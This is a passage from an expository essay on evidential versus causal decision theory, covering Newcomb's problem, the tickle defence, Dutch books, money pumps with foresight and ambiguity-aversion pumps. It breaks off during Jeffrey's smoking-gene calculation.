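# Money pumps and evidential decision theory: can an agent be exploited through the information it receives?

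## Evidential and causal decision theory, and how each uses information

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Most decision theorists hold that the agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent uses the probabilities it would have if it learned that it performs the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only the act's expected effects and keeps its current probabilities for anything the act cannot influence.

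The two rules usually pick the same act. Critics of EDT have argued that when they differ, someone could profit by controlling what an EDT agent learns. The idea goes back at least to 1982, when the philosopher Brian Skyrms noted that an EDT agent would sometimes pay not to be told something.

### Credence, utility and updating

A credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Both are subjective, so two people can have different credences in the same event, or want the same prize to different degrees, without either making a mistake.

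In an example from Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory*, a bettor must stake $1 on one of two horses, Red Cadeaux or Dunaden. He is 75 per cent confident that Red Cadeaux will win and 25 per cent that Dunaden will. Winning on Red Cadeaux has a utility of 8 for him, winning on Dunaden, which pays better, has a utility of 10, and losing either bet has a utility of 0. The expected utility of backing Red Cadeaux is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6, and that of backing Dunaden is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.5, so he should back Red Cadeaux.

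Now suppose that before he bets, a groom tells him that Red Cadeaux is limping. The bettor updates his credences using conditional probabilities. The probability of X given E, written Pr(X | E), is Pr(X and E) divided by Pr(E), which is the proportion of E's probability that falls on cases where X is also true. Say he gives such a report probability 0.9 if Dunaden is going to win and 0.1 if Red Cadeaux is. Then Pr(report and Dunaden wins) = 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and Pr(report and Red Cadeaux wins) = 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The report's total probability is therefore 0.3, so Pr(Dunaden wins | report) = 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75. His credence that Red Cadeaux will win falls to 0.25. Backing Red Cadeaux is now worth 2 and backing Dunaden 7.5, so he backs Dunaden instead.

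The bettor has followed the standard rule for learning, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls conditionalization. On receiving information E, an agent sets her new credence in any proposition equal to her old credence conditional on E, where E must be everything she has just learned. Litmus paper turning red might raise someone's credence that a liquid is acidic from 1/2 to 9/10, but perhaps not if she smells something alkaline at the same moment. This requirement matters more with messages, because someone who gets a message learns both its content and that the sender chose to send it. If the bettor knows that the groom has money on Dunaden, he should change his credences much less.

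### The two formulas

A decision theory has to let the probability of an outcome depend on the act. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is no fun in either case, and that she should therefore not study. She has forgotten that studying affects whether she passes. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, she is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not, which gives studying an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Although followers of EDT and CDT agree that she should study, they disagree about how to treat facts that an act indicates but cannot change.

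Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both rules in one notation, which they take from Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. Let K stand for a full description of the facts that the act cannot influence, such as the agent's genes, or how a coin landed yesterday. Write u(K, A) for the expected utility of doing A when K holds. This figure already contains the act's effects, since it averages over everything that A might bring about in those circumstances. Then the value of an act A is:

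EDT: V(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(K, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × u(K, A)

Both sums run over every possible K and differ only in their weights. EDT weights each K by its probability given that the agent does A, while CDT weights it by its unconditional probability, which is the same for every available act. Causal decision theorists have several other ways of writing their formula, which give the same verdicts in the standard cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* surveys them.

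V is the news value of act A, meaning how well the agent would expect things to go on learning that it does A. Ahmed therefore summarizes EDT as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Gallow points out that supposing one does A can provide information both about what the act will cause and about what the world was already like. CDT uses only the causal information, while EDT uses both kinds. The philosopher David Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, called EDT's approach "an irrational policy of managing the news".

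*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) compares the average utility among agents in a population who in fact do A with the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made everyone in the population do A. The two averages differ when a hidden factor leads agents both to do A and to fare badly, even if A harms nobody. An EDT agent uses its own estimate of the first average, and a CDT agent uses its own estimate of the second.

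### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the two theories disagree comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The agent knows all this, and also knows that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

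| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility go by dollars. The fact K that matters is whether the million is there. For an EDT agent its probability is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

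The EDT agent takes one box, and by a wide margin.

A CDT agent has some credence p that the million is there, and uses it for both acts:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is, so the agent doesn't need to settle on a value for p. This helps because p will change as the agent deliberates. An agent that becomes sure it will take both boxes should also become 99 per cent sure that the opaque box is empty, but it will still take both.

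One-boxing has the higher news value even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as her probability r of being right exceeds 0.5005. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out that figure when the magazine ran the puzzle in the 1970s. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, in which 89 correspondents would take one box and 37 would take both.

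Such a low threshold also makes the problem more realistic than it looks. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes predictors who would use only statistical patterns among people and could still be accurate enough for the two theories to recommend different choices. He thinks one should take both boxes when facing them. But Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor could succeed only by simulating the agent's thoughts, in which case an agent deliberating about the boxes could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation, and a follower of CDT would have a causal reason to take one box. The usual statement of the problem and the figures above leave out such possibilities.

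One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers never had a million to take, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He admitted with regret that a one-boxer could consistently reject this reply, and called the result a standoff. Neal and Sjölander both report, in 2026, that decision theorists have still not reached a consensus.

Newcomb's problem is therefore a poor way to show that EDT is mistaken. Isaacs and Levinstein, who do think that EDT is mistaken, add that followers of functional decision theory also take one box, but without giving news value any role. These agents ask what would happen if their decision procedure had a different output, and reason that the predictor's forecast depends on that procedure. Critics need a case in which the EDT agent does something that nearly everyone would call foolish, such as handing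 over money for no benefit.

### Received messages and the news an act carries

An EDT agent uses two kinds of information when it chooses. The first is evidence it receives before choosing, such as a letter, a test result or a glimpse inside a box. It updates on this evidence in the ordinary way, as a CDT agent would. The second is the evidence that performing an act would provide, which the agent does not yet have when it chooses. For each act, it works out what it would believe if it learned that it had performed that act, and it compares the acts on that basis.

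After the agent receives a message M, the weight on K becomes Pr(K | A and M) in the EDT formula and Pr(K | M) in the CDT formula. Both weights condition on M, but only the EDT weight also conditions on A. The evidence an act provides about K depends on what the agent already knows, so a message can change that evidence without giving the agent any new way to influence the world.

A message can remove that news. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem has a glass side, and the agent looks in before choosing. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a well-informed friend who can see the contents and would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. An EDT agent who saw the contents would agree. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that in this transparent version the choice no longer gives any information about the box. Pr(million |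 A and M) is 1 for both acts or 0 for both acts, and taking both is better by $1,000. So the EDT agent takes one box if the glass is covered and both if it is not, which gives whoever controls the cover some control over what the agent does.

Self-knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the textbook's version, the agent gets 1 unit of utility from smoking and loses 10 from cancer. Its credence in cancer is 0.8 given that it smokes and 0.2 given that it does not. Smoking has a news value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining has a news value of −2, so the EDT agent abstains. The CDT agent smokes, because smoking is 1 unit better whether or not it has the gene.

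Defenders of EDT answer that the agent can feel whether it wants a cigarette, and that this craving is itself information about the gene. Once the agent has updated on the craving, smoking gives it no further evidence about the gene, so the EDT agent smokes, as the CDT agent does. This argument, known as the tickle defence, holds that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more from its act, so EDT and CDT agree.

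The scope of the defence is less clear. Gallow objects that an agent may lack introspective access to its credences and desires, and that even with such access it may not know how they will determine its choice. He adds that EDT can be used to judge the act of someone who never reflected. Neal blocks the defence in Newcomb's problem by stipulating that nothing the agent knows, including its headaches and its first inclination towards one box, may alter its estimate of the predictor's accuracy given the act.

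A message can also make an act evidence about something it was previously independent of. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the agent is about to raise its left or right hand. Its choice of hand is not evidence about the coin. A reliable predictor, who has seen the coin and predicted the agent's choice, then sends a note. The agent knows she would send it only if the coin landed heads and she predicted the right hand, or the coin landed tails and she predicted the left. After reading the note, the agent should regard raising its right hand as strong evidence of heads. If it hopes for heads, an EDT agent now has a reason to raise its right hand and would pay a little to be able to do so. A CDT agent who reads the same note may well change its credence in heads, but it uses the same new credence to evaluate both hands, so it sees no reason to pay.

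Critics of EDT have used this structure in problems where money is at stake. In the Evidential Blackmail problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an investor receives a demand for $100 million. The demand arrives only if the investor will pay and there is no scandal at a company it has invested in, or if the investor will refuse and there is a scandal that costs it $150 million. An EDT agent that has read the demand pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

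The other alleged exploits also combine the two routes. In some, the exploiter sells the agent the chance to stay ignorant, so that its later act will still be evidence of a good outcome. In others, he announces a forecast about the agent's next bet. Each is meant to show that someone who controls what an EDT agent learns can build something like a money pump, which is a sequence of choices, known to the agent in advance, in which it pays for something it could have kept for free.

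## Dutch books and money pumps, 1926 to 2026: how they are built and what they are taken to show

The argument that someone could exploit an EDT agent is modelled on two older arguments, the money pump and the Dutch book, which were not originally about EDT. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money however things turn out. Philosophers usually use Dutch books to criticize credences and money pumps to criticize preferences, although *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) treats a Dutch book as one kind of money pump. Philosophers have disagreed for a century about which losses are a sign of irrationality, and the cases against EDT depend on the answer.

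### Bets against incoherent credences

Frank Ramsey wrote in passing in 1926 that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, a cunning bettor could make a book against that person, who would then lose whatever happened. Bruno de Finetti worked with the same idea in 1937 and called a person's credences "coherent" if nobody could make such a book against that person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the construction in de Finetti's form. A bet on a proposition H is a ticket that pays a stake S if H is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence q in H regards qS as the fair price and will buy or sell the ticket at that price. A buyer gains S − qS if H is true and loses qS if it is false, so the expected gain at credence q is zero.

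One law of probability requires that if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. Suppose a bettor breaks this law in a ten-horse race that includes Red Cadeaux and Dunaden. He has a credence of 0.3 in each horse winning, but a credence of only 0.4 that one of the two will win. A bookie sells him a $100 ticket on each horse for $30, then buys a $100 ticket on "Red Cadeaux or Dunaden" from him for $40. The bettor is now down $20. If either horse wins, he collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on another. If neither wins, no ticket pays. He therefore loses $20 in every case, although he thought each price fair. If his credence that one of the two would win had been above 0.6, the bookie would have reversed each trade.

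The bookie can work out the whole scheme from the bettor's credences, without any inside information about the race. The bettor could work it out too.

Vulnerability to a Dutch book is a reason to have coherent credences only if having them prevents the loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at an agent's prices guarantees a loss if those prices obey the laws of probability. Likewise, a loss by EDT agents favours CDT only if CDT agents avoid losses of that kind, and critics have used Dutch books against CDT too.

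### Preferences that run in a circle

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in prestige.

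She holds contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C. She then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean is again offering her C.

Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was meant to prove quite this much. Its point may have been only that the candidate would regret whichever contract she chose. Later writers treated the payments as the point, and Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" in 1965.

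The payments could be in any currency the agent cares about. The argument requires only that someone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it. Without this assumption, an agent could avoid exploitation by having preferences she would never pay to satisfy.

### A Dutch book over time

Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to update other than by conditionalization, and Teller first reported it in 1973. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) gives the example of Aggu, who will watch two flips of a coin that he believes to be fair. If the first flip lands heads, he will become 90 per cent confident that the second will land tails, because he will think tails is due. Conditionalization would leave him at 50 per cent.

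With Neth's stakes multiplied by 100 and read as dollars, the bookie begins by selling Aggu three tickets, at prices that Aggu considers fair:

- Ticket 1 costs $25 and pays $100 if both flips land heads.
- Ticket 2 costs $25 and pays $50 if the first flip lands tails.
- Ticket 3 costs $20 and pays $40 if the first flip lands heads.

If the first flip lands heads, the bookie pays Aggu $10 for ticket 4, which obliges Aggu to pay $100 if the second flip lands heads. Aggu accepts the $10 because he now gives heads on the second flip a probability of only 0.1.

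| | Tails first | Heads, then tails | Heads, then heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of tickets 1 to 3 | −$70 | −$70 | −$70 |
| Ticket 1 | 0 | 0 | +$100 |
| Ticket 2 | +$50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket 3 | 0 | +$40 | +$40 |
| Ticket 4 | not offered | +$10 | +$10 − $100 |
| Total | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 |

Tickets 1 and 2 together amount to a $50 bet that the second flip will land heads, with a refund if the first lands tails. If the first flip lands heads, Aggu sells the same bet back for $10 and loses $40, and if it lands tails, he loses nothing. Ticket 3 is a side bet that spreads that loss so that he loses $20 either way. All of the bookie's profit therefore comes from the gap between the price Aggu sets in advance for a bet conditional on heads and the price he will accept once he has seen heads. An agent who conditionalizes has no such gap, and Skyrms showed in 1987 that nobody can make a Dutch book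 over time against such an agent.

The bookie must know beforehand how Aggu will update. Lewis accepted that if the bookie knew this and the agent did not, the bookie would profit from superior knowledge, "which establishes nothing derogatory about your rationality".

### Foresight, and pumps that defeat it

The candidate in the dean's office treats each offer as if it were the last. If she had known which offers were coming, she could have avoided the losses by backward induction, which means working out what she would choose at the last step and using that to decide what to choose at each earlier step.

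A simplified version of the story, in which only the last trade costs money, shows how. The dean will offer C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B at a price of $20. Let A− stand for a full professorship with $20 less in the bank, and suppose the candidate prefers A− to B and C to A−. She would accept the third offer. At the second offer, then, accepting would leave her with A− and refusing would leave her with C, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between C and A, and she accepts it. She swaps once, keeps contract C and pays nothing.

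In 2000, Rabinowicz designed a pump that works even against an agent with foresight. The exploiter makes three offers in all, repeating any that the agent refuses. Backward induction leads the agent to accept all three and pay. But to reason this way, she has to predict what she would do after refusing an offer she ought to have accepted. Critics of backward induction ask why she should trust herself to choose rationally at a point she could reach only by choosing irrationally.

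Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, got round this difficulty by changing the order of the offers, so that the agent pays at the start. With the dean's contracts, their decision tree looks like this:

```
The candidate holds contract A.

Offer 1: pay $20 to keep A and end the matter
   |--- accept --->  A-   (full professorship, $20 poorer)
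   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 2: swap A for B
   |--- accept --->  B    (associate professorship)
   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 3: swap A for C
   |--- accept --->  C    (assistant professorship)
   |
 refuse
   |
   '-------------->  A    (full professorship, nothing paid)
```

At offer 3 she would take C, since she prefers it to A. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at offer 1 she is choosing between A− and B. She prefers A−, so she pays $20 to keep a contract she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

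In this tree, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore need only a weaker assumption: the agent stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at points that she can reach by rational choices. They argue by contradiction, supposing that refusing offer 1 is rational. She is then still rational at offer 2. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, she would expect to choose rationally at offer 3 and take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 cannot be rational, and she would take B. She can foresee this at offer 1, and she prefers A− to B, so she cannot rationally refuse offer 1. This contradicts the supposition, so she must pay.

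Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a longer version that costs the agent more than a million dollars instead of twenty. It works if she still prefers each option to the next one in the cycle when it costs one cent more. The first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02, the next is B for $1,000,000.01, the next is C for $1,000,000.00, and so on through the cycle until the price reaches zero. At every step she would rather accept than wait for the next offer, so she accepts the first.

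In 2017 Ahmed suggested that an agent could escape the pump by refusing, wherever possible, any option that might lead to a result it would have rejected from the full menu at the start. The candidate would never pick A− from a menu that also contained A, so she would turn down offer 1. Gustafsson replies that the argument by contradiction still applies to her, and he also has a pump that this rule does not block. Suppose the candidate holds a lottery ticket that gives her a one-third chance of each of the three contracts. The dean offers to leave her alone for $20. If she declines, he will wait for the draw and then offer to swap the contract she has drawn for the one she prefers to it, for $40. She would accept the swap whichever contract she drew (assuming that her preferences survive a $40 charge), and so would end up with the same three chances and $40 less. To avoid this, she pays the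 $20. Ahmed's rule does not stop her from paying, because at the start she would have rejected both of the results she can expect.

### Why a possible loss might count against an agent

Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one that takes an alleged requirement of rationality and describes a possible situation in which agents who violate the requirement, but are otherwise rational, pay for something they could have kept for free. The agents must know in advance which decision problem they face.

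The argument requires only that the situation be possible, but most people will never meet a dean like this one. Gustafsson answers that there is no such thing as rational luck, meaning that whether an agent's preferences are rational cannot depend on whom it happens to meet. If its preferences would force it to choose irrationally in some situation, they are flawed in every situation. Similarly, a calculator that gets one rare sum wrong is faulty even if nobody ever types in that sum.

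Ramsey thought that someone who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the same options were put to him. The bettor with the three tickets, for example, values a ticket on "Red Cadeaux or Dunaden" at $40 and a pair of tickets, one on each horse, at $60, although the single ticket and the pair pay exactly the same. The bookie profits from this inconsistency, but it would exist without him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a loss exposes a defect internal to the agent if someone could construct it from the agent's own credences and values, but not if it requires a better-informed bookie.

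Not every Dutch book fits this description well. Someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be only 80 per cent sure that the theorem is true. This breaks the laws of probability if they require certainty about every logical or necessary truth, but she need not be valuing one thing in two ways, and her doubt looks sensible given what she knows. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a stricter test, on which an agent is incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. Dutch book arguments for the ordinary laws of probability still work under this test, but Mahtani leaves open whether there is one for conditionalization.

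In a money pump, the agent's choices defeat its own preferences. The candidate prefers A to A− and ends up with A−, even though nobody deceived or forced her. Some philosophers reply that she had no real chance of keeping A for free, since at offer 1 she cannot make her later self refuse offers 2 and 3, and so paying is the best she can do. Gustafsson agrees that paying is her best option. But her later self would fail to refuse those offers only because her preferences are cyclic, and he is criticizing those preferences rather than her first choice.

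Hedden compares the candidate to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose sensibly but both end up worse off than they could have been. Nobody concludes from this that the players are irrational. Gustafsson points out that the players want different things, whereas the candidate wants the same things throughout and so should be able to cooperate with herself.

Information complicates this reply, because an agent's preferences among its options can change when it learns something. This is often harmless. The bettor who hears that Red Cadeaux is limping switches to Dunaden, and he would have agreed beforehand to switch if he heard that. The change is troubling when the agent can foresee what it will choose after hearing a message and would already pay to prevent that choice.

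### The view that exploitability is only a practical risk

An agent can always refuse to bet, and many philosophers think this limits what any Dutch book can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects this and other objections, including that an incoherent agent may have good reason to think it will never meet a clever bookie. Another objection is that if the bookie in the racing example took the other side of every bet, the bettor would be certain to make $20, which Hájek calls a "Czech book". If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to avoid incoherent credences, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be a reason to have them. Hájek responds by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent agents can then make sure gains too, but only incoherent agents are open to sure losses.

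Money pumps face similar objections. Pettigrew notes that an agent may think it will probably never face one, and Parfit notes that cyclic preferences might sometimes have good effects. Gustafsson accepts both points but denies that they matter, because he is not arguing that rational preferences are useful. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Steele constructs a Dutch-book-style argument over time for the standard axioms of expected utility, but grants that some people deny that sure losses are important.

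Most of these objections work against the claim that exploitable agents will lose money. They are much weaker against the claim that such agents evaluate things inconsistently, which doesn't depend on how many bookies there are.

Neth offers a more direct defence of agents who accept sure losses. His agent Beatrice watches the same two coin flips as Aggu. She plans to conditionalize, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will slip and expect tails after heads. In dollars again, a bookie sells her three tickets for $52 in total:

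- For $47.50, a ticket that pays $50 unless the first flip lands heads and she slips.
- For $2, a ticket that pays $40 if the first flip lands heads and she slips.
- For $2.50, a ticket that pays $100 if both flips land heads and she slips.

If she slips after a first head, he pays her $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the second flip lands heads. She loses $2 in every case, even if she conditionalizes perfectly.

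The two cheaper tickets act as insurance against her own mistakes. Without them she would usually make $2.50, but if she made a mistake she would lose either $37.50 or $137.50. On average she would still lose $2. Neth compares her to someone who buys fire insurance, which people don't generally consider irrational even though it leaves the buyer a little poorer whether or not the house burns down.

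Beatrice can't protect herself just by refusing bets today, because she doesn't fully control whether she will sell a ticket too cheaply tomorrow. Neth adds that, other things being equal, she should avoid seeing the first flip if she can, so paying to stay ignorant isn't always foolish.

Beatrice can use this defence because she loses through doubting that she will follow her own rule. If an EDT agent loses even though it is certain that it will update correctly and follow EDT exactly, it cannot claim that it was insuring itself against a lapse.

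### What makes a test fair

An agent that takes a bad deal because it did not know another offer was coming has only been unlucky. A test of its rationality requires that it know the whole problem in advance, including every offer, every message it might receive, and the conditions under which each will arrive. The agent must also know something about itself. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) examine the Dutch book argument for the principle that an agent's credences should match its estimates of its future credences. They find that the dispute about this argument depends on whether agents who are unsure of their own credences can still be relied on to act on them.

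Lewis holds, as do Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, that losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. This is awkward for critics of EDT, whose exploiters tend to be predictors or people who know what a letter says before the agent opens it. In the Evidential Blackmail problem, the sender of the demand knows whether there is a scandal and the investor does not. Gustafsson mentions a less strict standard that Briggs suggested in 2010, which allows the exploiter to know more as long as he behaves as the agent expects. The blackmailer meets this standard, since the investor knows exactly when a demand would arrive. Someone who insists on the stricter standard can still dismiss the case.

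A better plan must also have been available to the agent. Gustafsson defines a plan as available if the agent could intentionally follow it from the start. In his money pumps, the better plan is to refuse every offer. He distinguishes neglecting such a plan from merely ending up with something one likes less than some alternative, which can happen even to agents with impeccable preferences when they face an infinite series of trades.

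The last thing to settle is how bad the loss is, and the word "exploit" covers three grades of it.

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss | The agent does worse than under another available plan in every state of the world | Aggu, who is $20 down however the coin lands |
| Dominated plan | The agent never does better than under another available plan, and in at least one state does worse | Someone who gives away $20 if a coin lands heads, for nothing in return |
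| Expected loss | The agent does worse on average, as judged before the information arrives, but may come out ahead | Beatrice without her insurance, who usually makes $2.50 but loses $2 on average |

Terminology varies. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, calls a strategy dominated only if some available alternative does better in every possible state. In the table, dominance in this sense is classed as a certain loss.

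A certain loss is the strongest evidence, because the agent can see that the other plan was better without using probabilities. An expected loss depends on whose probabilities one uses, and from what time. If they are the agent's own probabilities from before the information arrives, the agent can at least agree that it has a problem.

But even a certain loss, the top grade in the table, needs careful interpretation with EDT. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is a certain loss by this standard, because it gives up $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. An EDT agent knows this and does not mind, and a critic who only points to the missing $1,000 is restating the case for CDT. To make progress, the critic has to find a loss that the EDT agent would itself regret in advance. For example, the agent might prefer the cheaper plan by its own news values but foresee that it will not carry it out.

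### A money pump for agents who dislike ambiguity

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, also use the arrival of information to build a money pump in this way, but against a different kind of agent. They consider people who prefer to bet where they know the odds. Suppose two urns contain red and black balls, and someone will draw one ball from each. The agent knows that half the balls in the first urn are red but has no information about the mixture in the second. Many people would rather have a $100 ticket on red from the first urn than one on red from the second, and they have the same preference when the tickets are on black. Daniel Ellsberg described such preferences in 1961. He was sympathetic to them and denied that they amount to throwing away utility.

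Elga and Gustafsson's argument depends on what happens when the agent learns whether the two balls match in colour.

| Ticket | Both red | Both black | Known red, mystery black | Known black, mystery red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red from known urn | $100 | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red from mystery urn | $100 | 0 | 0 | $100 |
| Black from known urn | 0 | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black from mystery urn | 0 | $100 | $100 | 0 |

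They assume that once the agent has learned something, it compares tickets only by their payouts in the cases that are still possible. They call this Learning Elimination. If a lottery player learns that the winning number was either 5 or 18, she should not care what her ticket would have paid on 212.

If the agent learns that the colours match, only the first two columns remain. The two red tickets then pay the same, and so do the two black tickets, so the agent is indifferent within each pair. If it learns that the colours differ, only the last two columns remain, and it either prefers the known red ticket to the mystery red ticket or does not. If it does not, the mystery red ticket will look at least as good as the known red one after either announcement, although the agent prefers the known one beforehand. If it does, it must also prefer the mystery black ticket to the known black one,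 because in the last two columns the known red ticket pays the same as the mystery black one, and the mystery red ticket pays the same as the known black one. The mystery black ticket will then look at least as good as the known black one after either announcement, although the agent prefers the known one beforehand. In both cases, the agent can foresee that it will lose one of its current preferences whatever it hears. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal.

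The reversal can make the agent lose money in the case with the red tickets. Suppose the agent holds the known red ticket with a $1 fee attached. It can pay another $1 to keep that ticket for good without hearing the announcement. If it declines, it will hear whether the colours match and may then exchange its ticket for the mystery red ticket, which has no fee. After either announcement, it would make the exchange, because it would find the mystery ticket at least as good as the known one, and therefore better than the known one with a fee. But before the announcement, it prefers the known ticket with $2 in fees to the mystery ticket, as long as its dislike of ambiguity is worth more than $2 to it. So it pays the extra dollar. If it had turned down both offers, it would have kept the same ticket and been $1 richer, whatever the colour of the balls.

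The initial $1 fee breaks ties, since after the announcement the agent might be indifferent between the two tickets. Elga and Gustafsson have a second version, for agents who do not think ahead, in which the agent buys the known ticket before the announcement and gives it up afterwards.

This pump does well on the tests above. The agent knows the whole problem, and the exploiter does not need to know the colours when he makes his first offer. He makes the same second offer after either announcement, and the agent's loss is certain. The main replies are to deny that turning down both offers was an available plan, or to recommend resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan made at the outset. Earlier results of this kind had gaps. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in 2009, exploited ambiguity-averse agents only if those agents ignored what they would later choose. Seidenfeld's 1988 result covered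 agents who look ahead but needed a stronger form of backward induction. Elga and Gustafsson use the same limited form as the pump that starts with a payment. They concede that a full argument against ambiguity aversion would also require an analogue of Lehman and Kemeny's theorem, showing that agents with suitable preferences escape such pumps.

The argument does not automatically extend to EDT, because an EDT agent can violate Learning Elimination. The agent that has read the predictor's note about the coin would pay to raise its right hand, even though the payoff is the same for either hand whichever way the coin landed, because it compares the news the two acts carry as well as their payoffs. But the step from an anticipated reversal to a money pump does not rely on Learning Elimination. If an EDT agent now prefers X to Y, and knows that it will prefer Y to X whatever it learns, someone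 can charge it to avoid learning, provided that agreeing to listen is not itself good or bad news.

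## 1965 to 1990: when an evidential agent pays not to learn

EDT took its modern form in 1965, when the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published *The Logic of Decision*. Earlier theories, including the one in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), kept acts, states of the world and consequences apart. Jeffrey treated all three as propositions, and on his account an agent acts by making a proposition true. He gave a single formula for how desirable any proposition X is:

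V(X) = Σ Pr(Y | X) × V(X and Y)

The sum runs over any set of propositions Y of which exactly one must be true. In the later text *Decision*, Jeffrey notes that someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they cannot affect the weather. The formula ranks acts the same way, as news that the agent can bring about.

In 1981, Lewis called evidential decision theory (EDT) "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical", but he accused it of managing the news and wrote that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Ahmed prefers to reserve the ostrich comparison for a theory that would have agents tamper with their own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him that EDT does not recommend the pill. Taking it would be no evidence that things really were fantastic, and an EDT agent evaluates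 the pill with the credences it has beforehand. Gallow's objection to EDT is narrower. He does not object to managing the news as such, but thinks that EDT manages the wrong kind of news, because it does not separate good news about what nature has provided from good news about what the act improves.

If an agent prefers not to learn something, someone could charge it to avoid the information. Whether an EDT agent has this preference depends on how much evidence its acts provide about the world, which defenders of EDT disputed throughout the 1980s.

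### The smoking gene and the tickle defence

The smoking case goes back to the late 1950s, when the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the possibility that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Philosophers often replace the gene with a brain lesion.

Jeffrey worked through the case with a smoker who is 30 per cent confident of having the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.9 and other people with probability 0.5. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.2 and other people with probability 0.01, whether or not they smoke. So:

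Pr(cancer | smokes) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.093

Pr(cancer | quits) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.025

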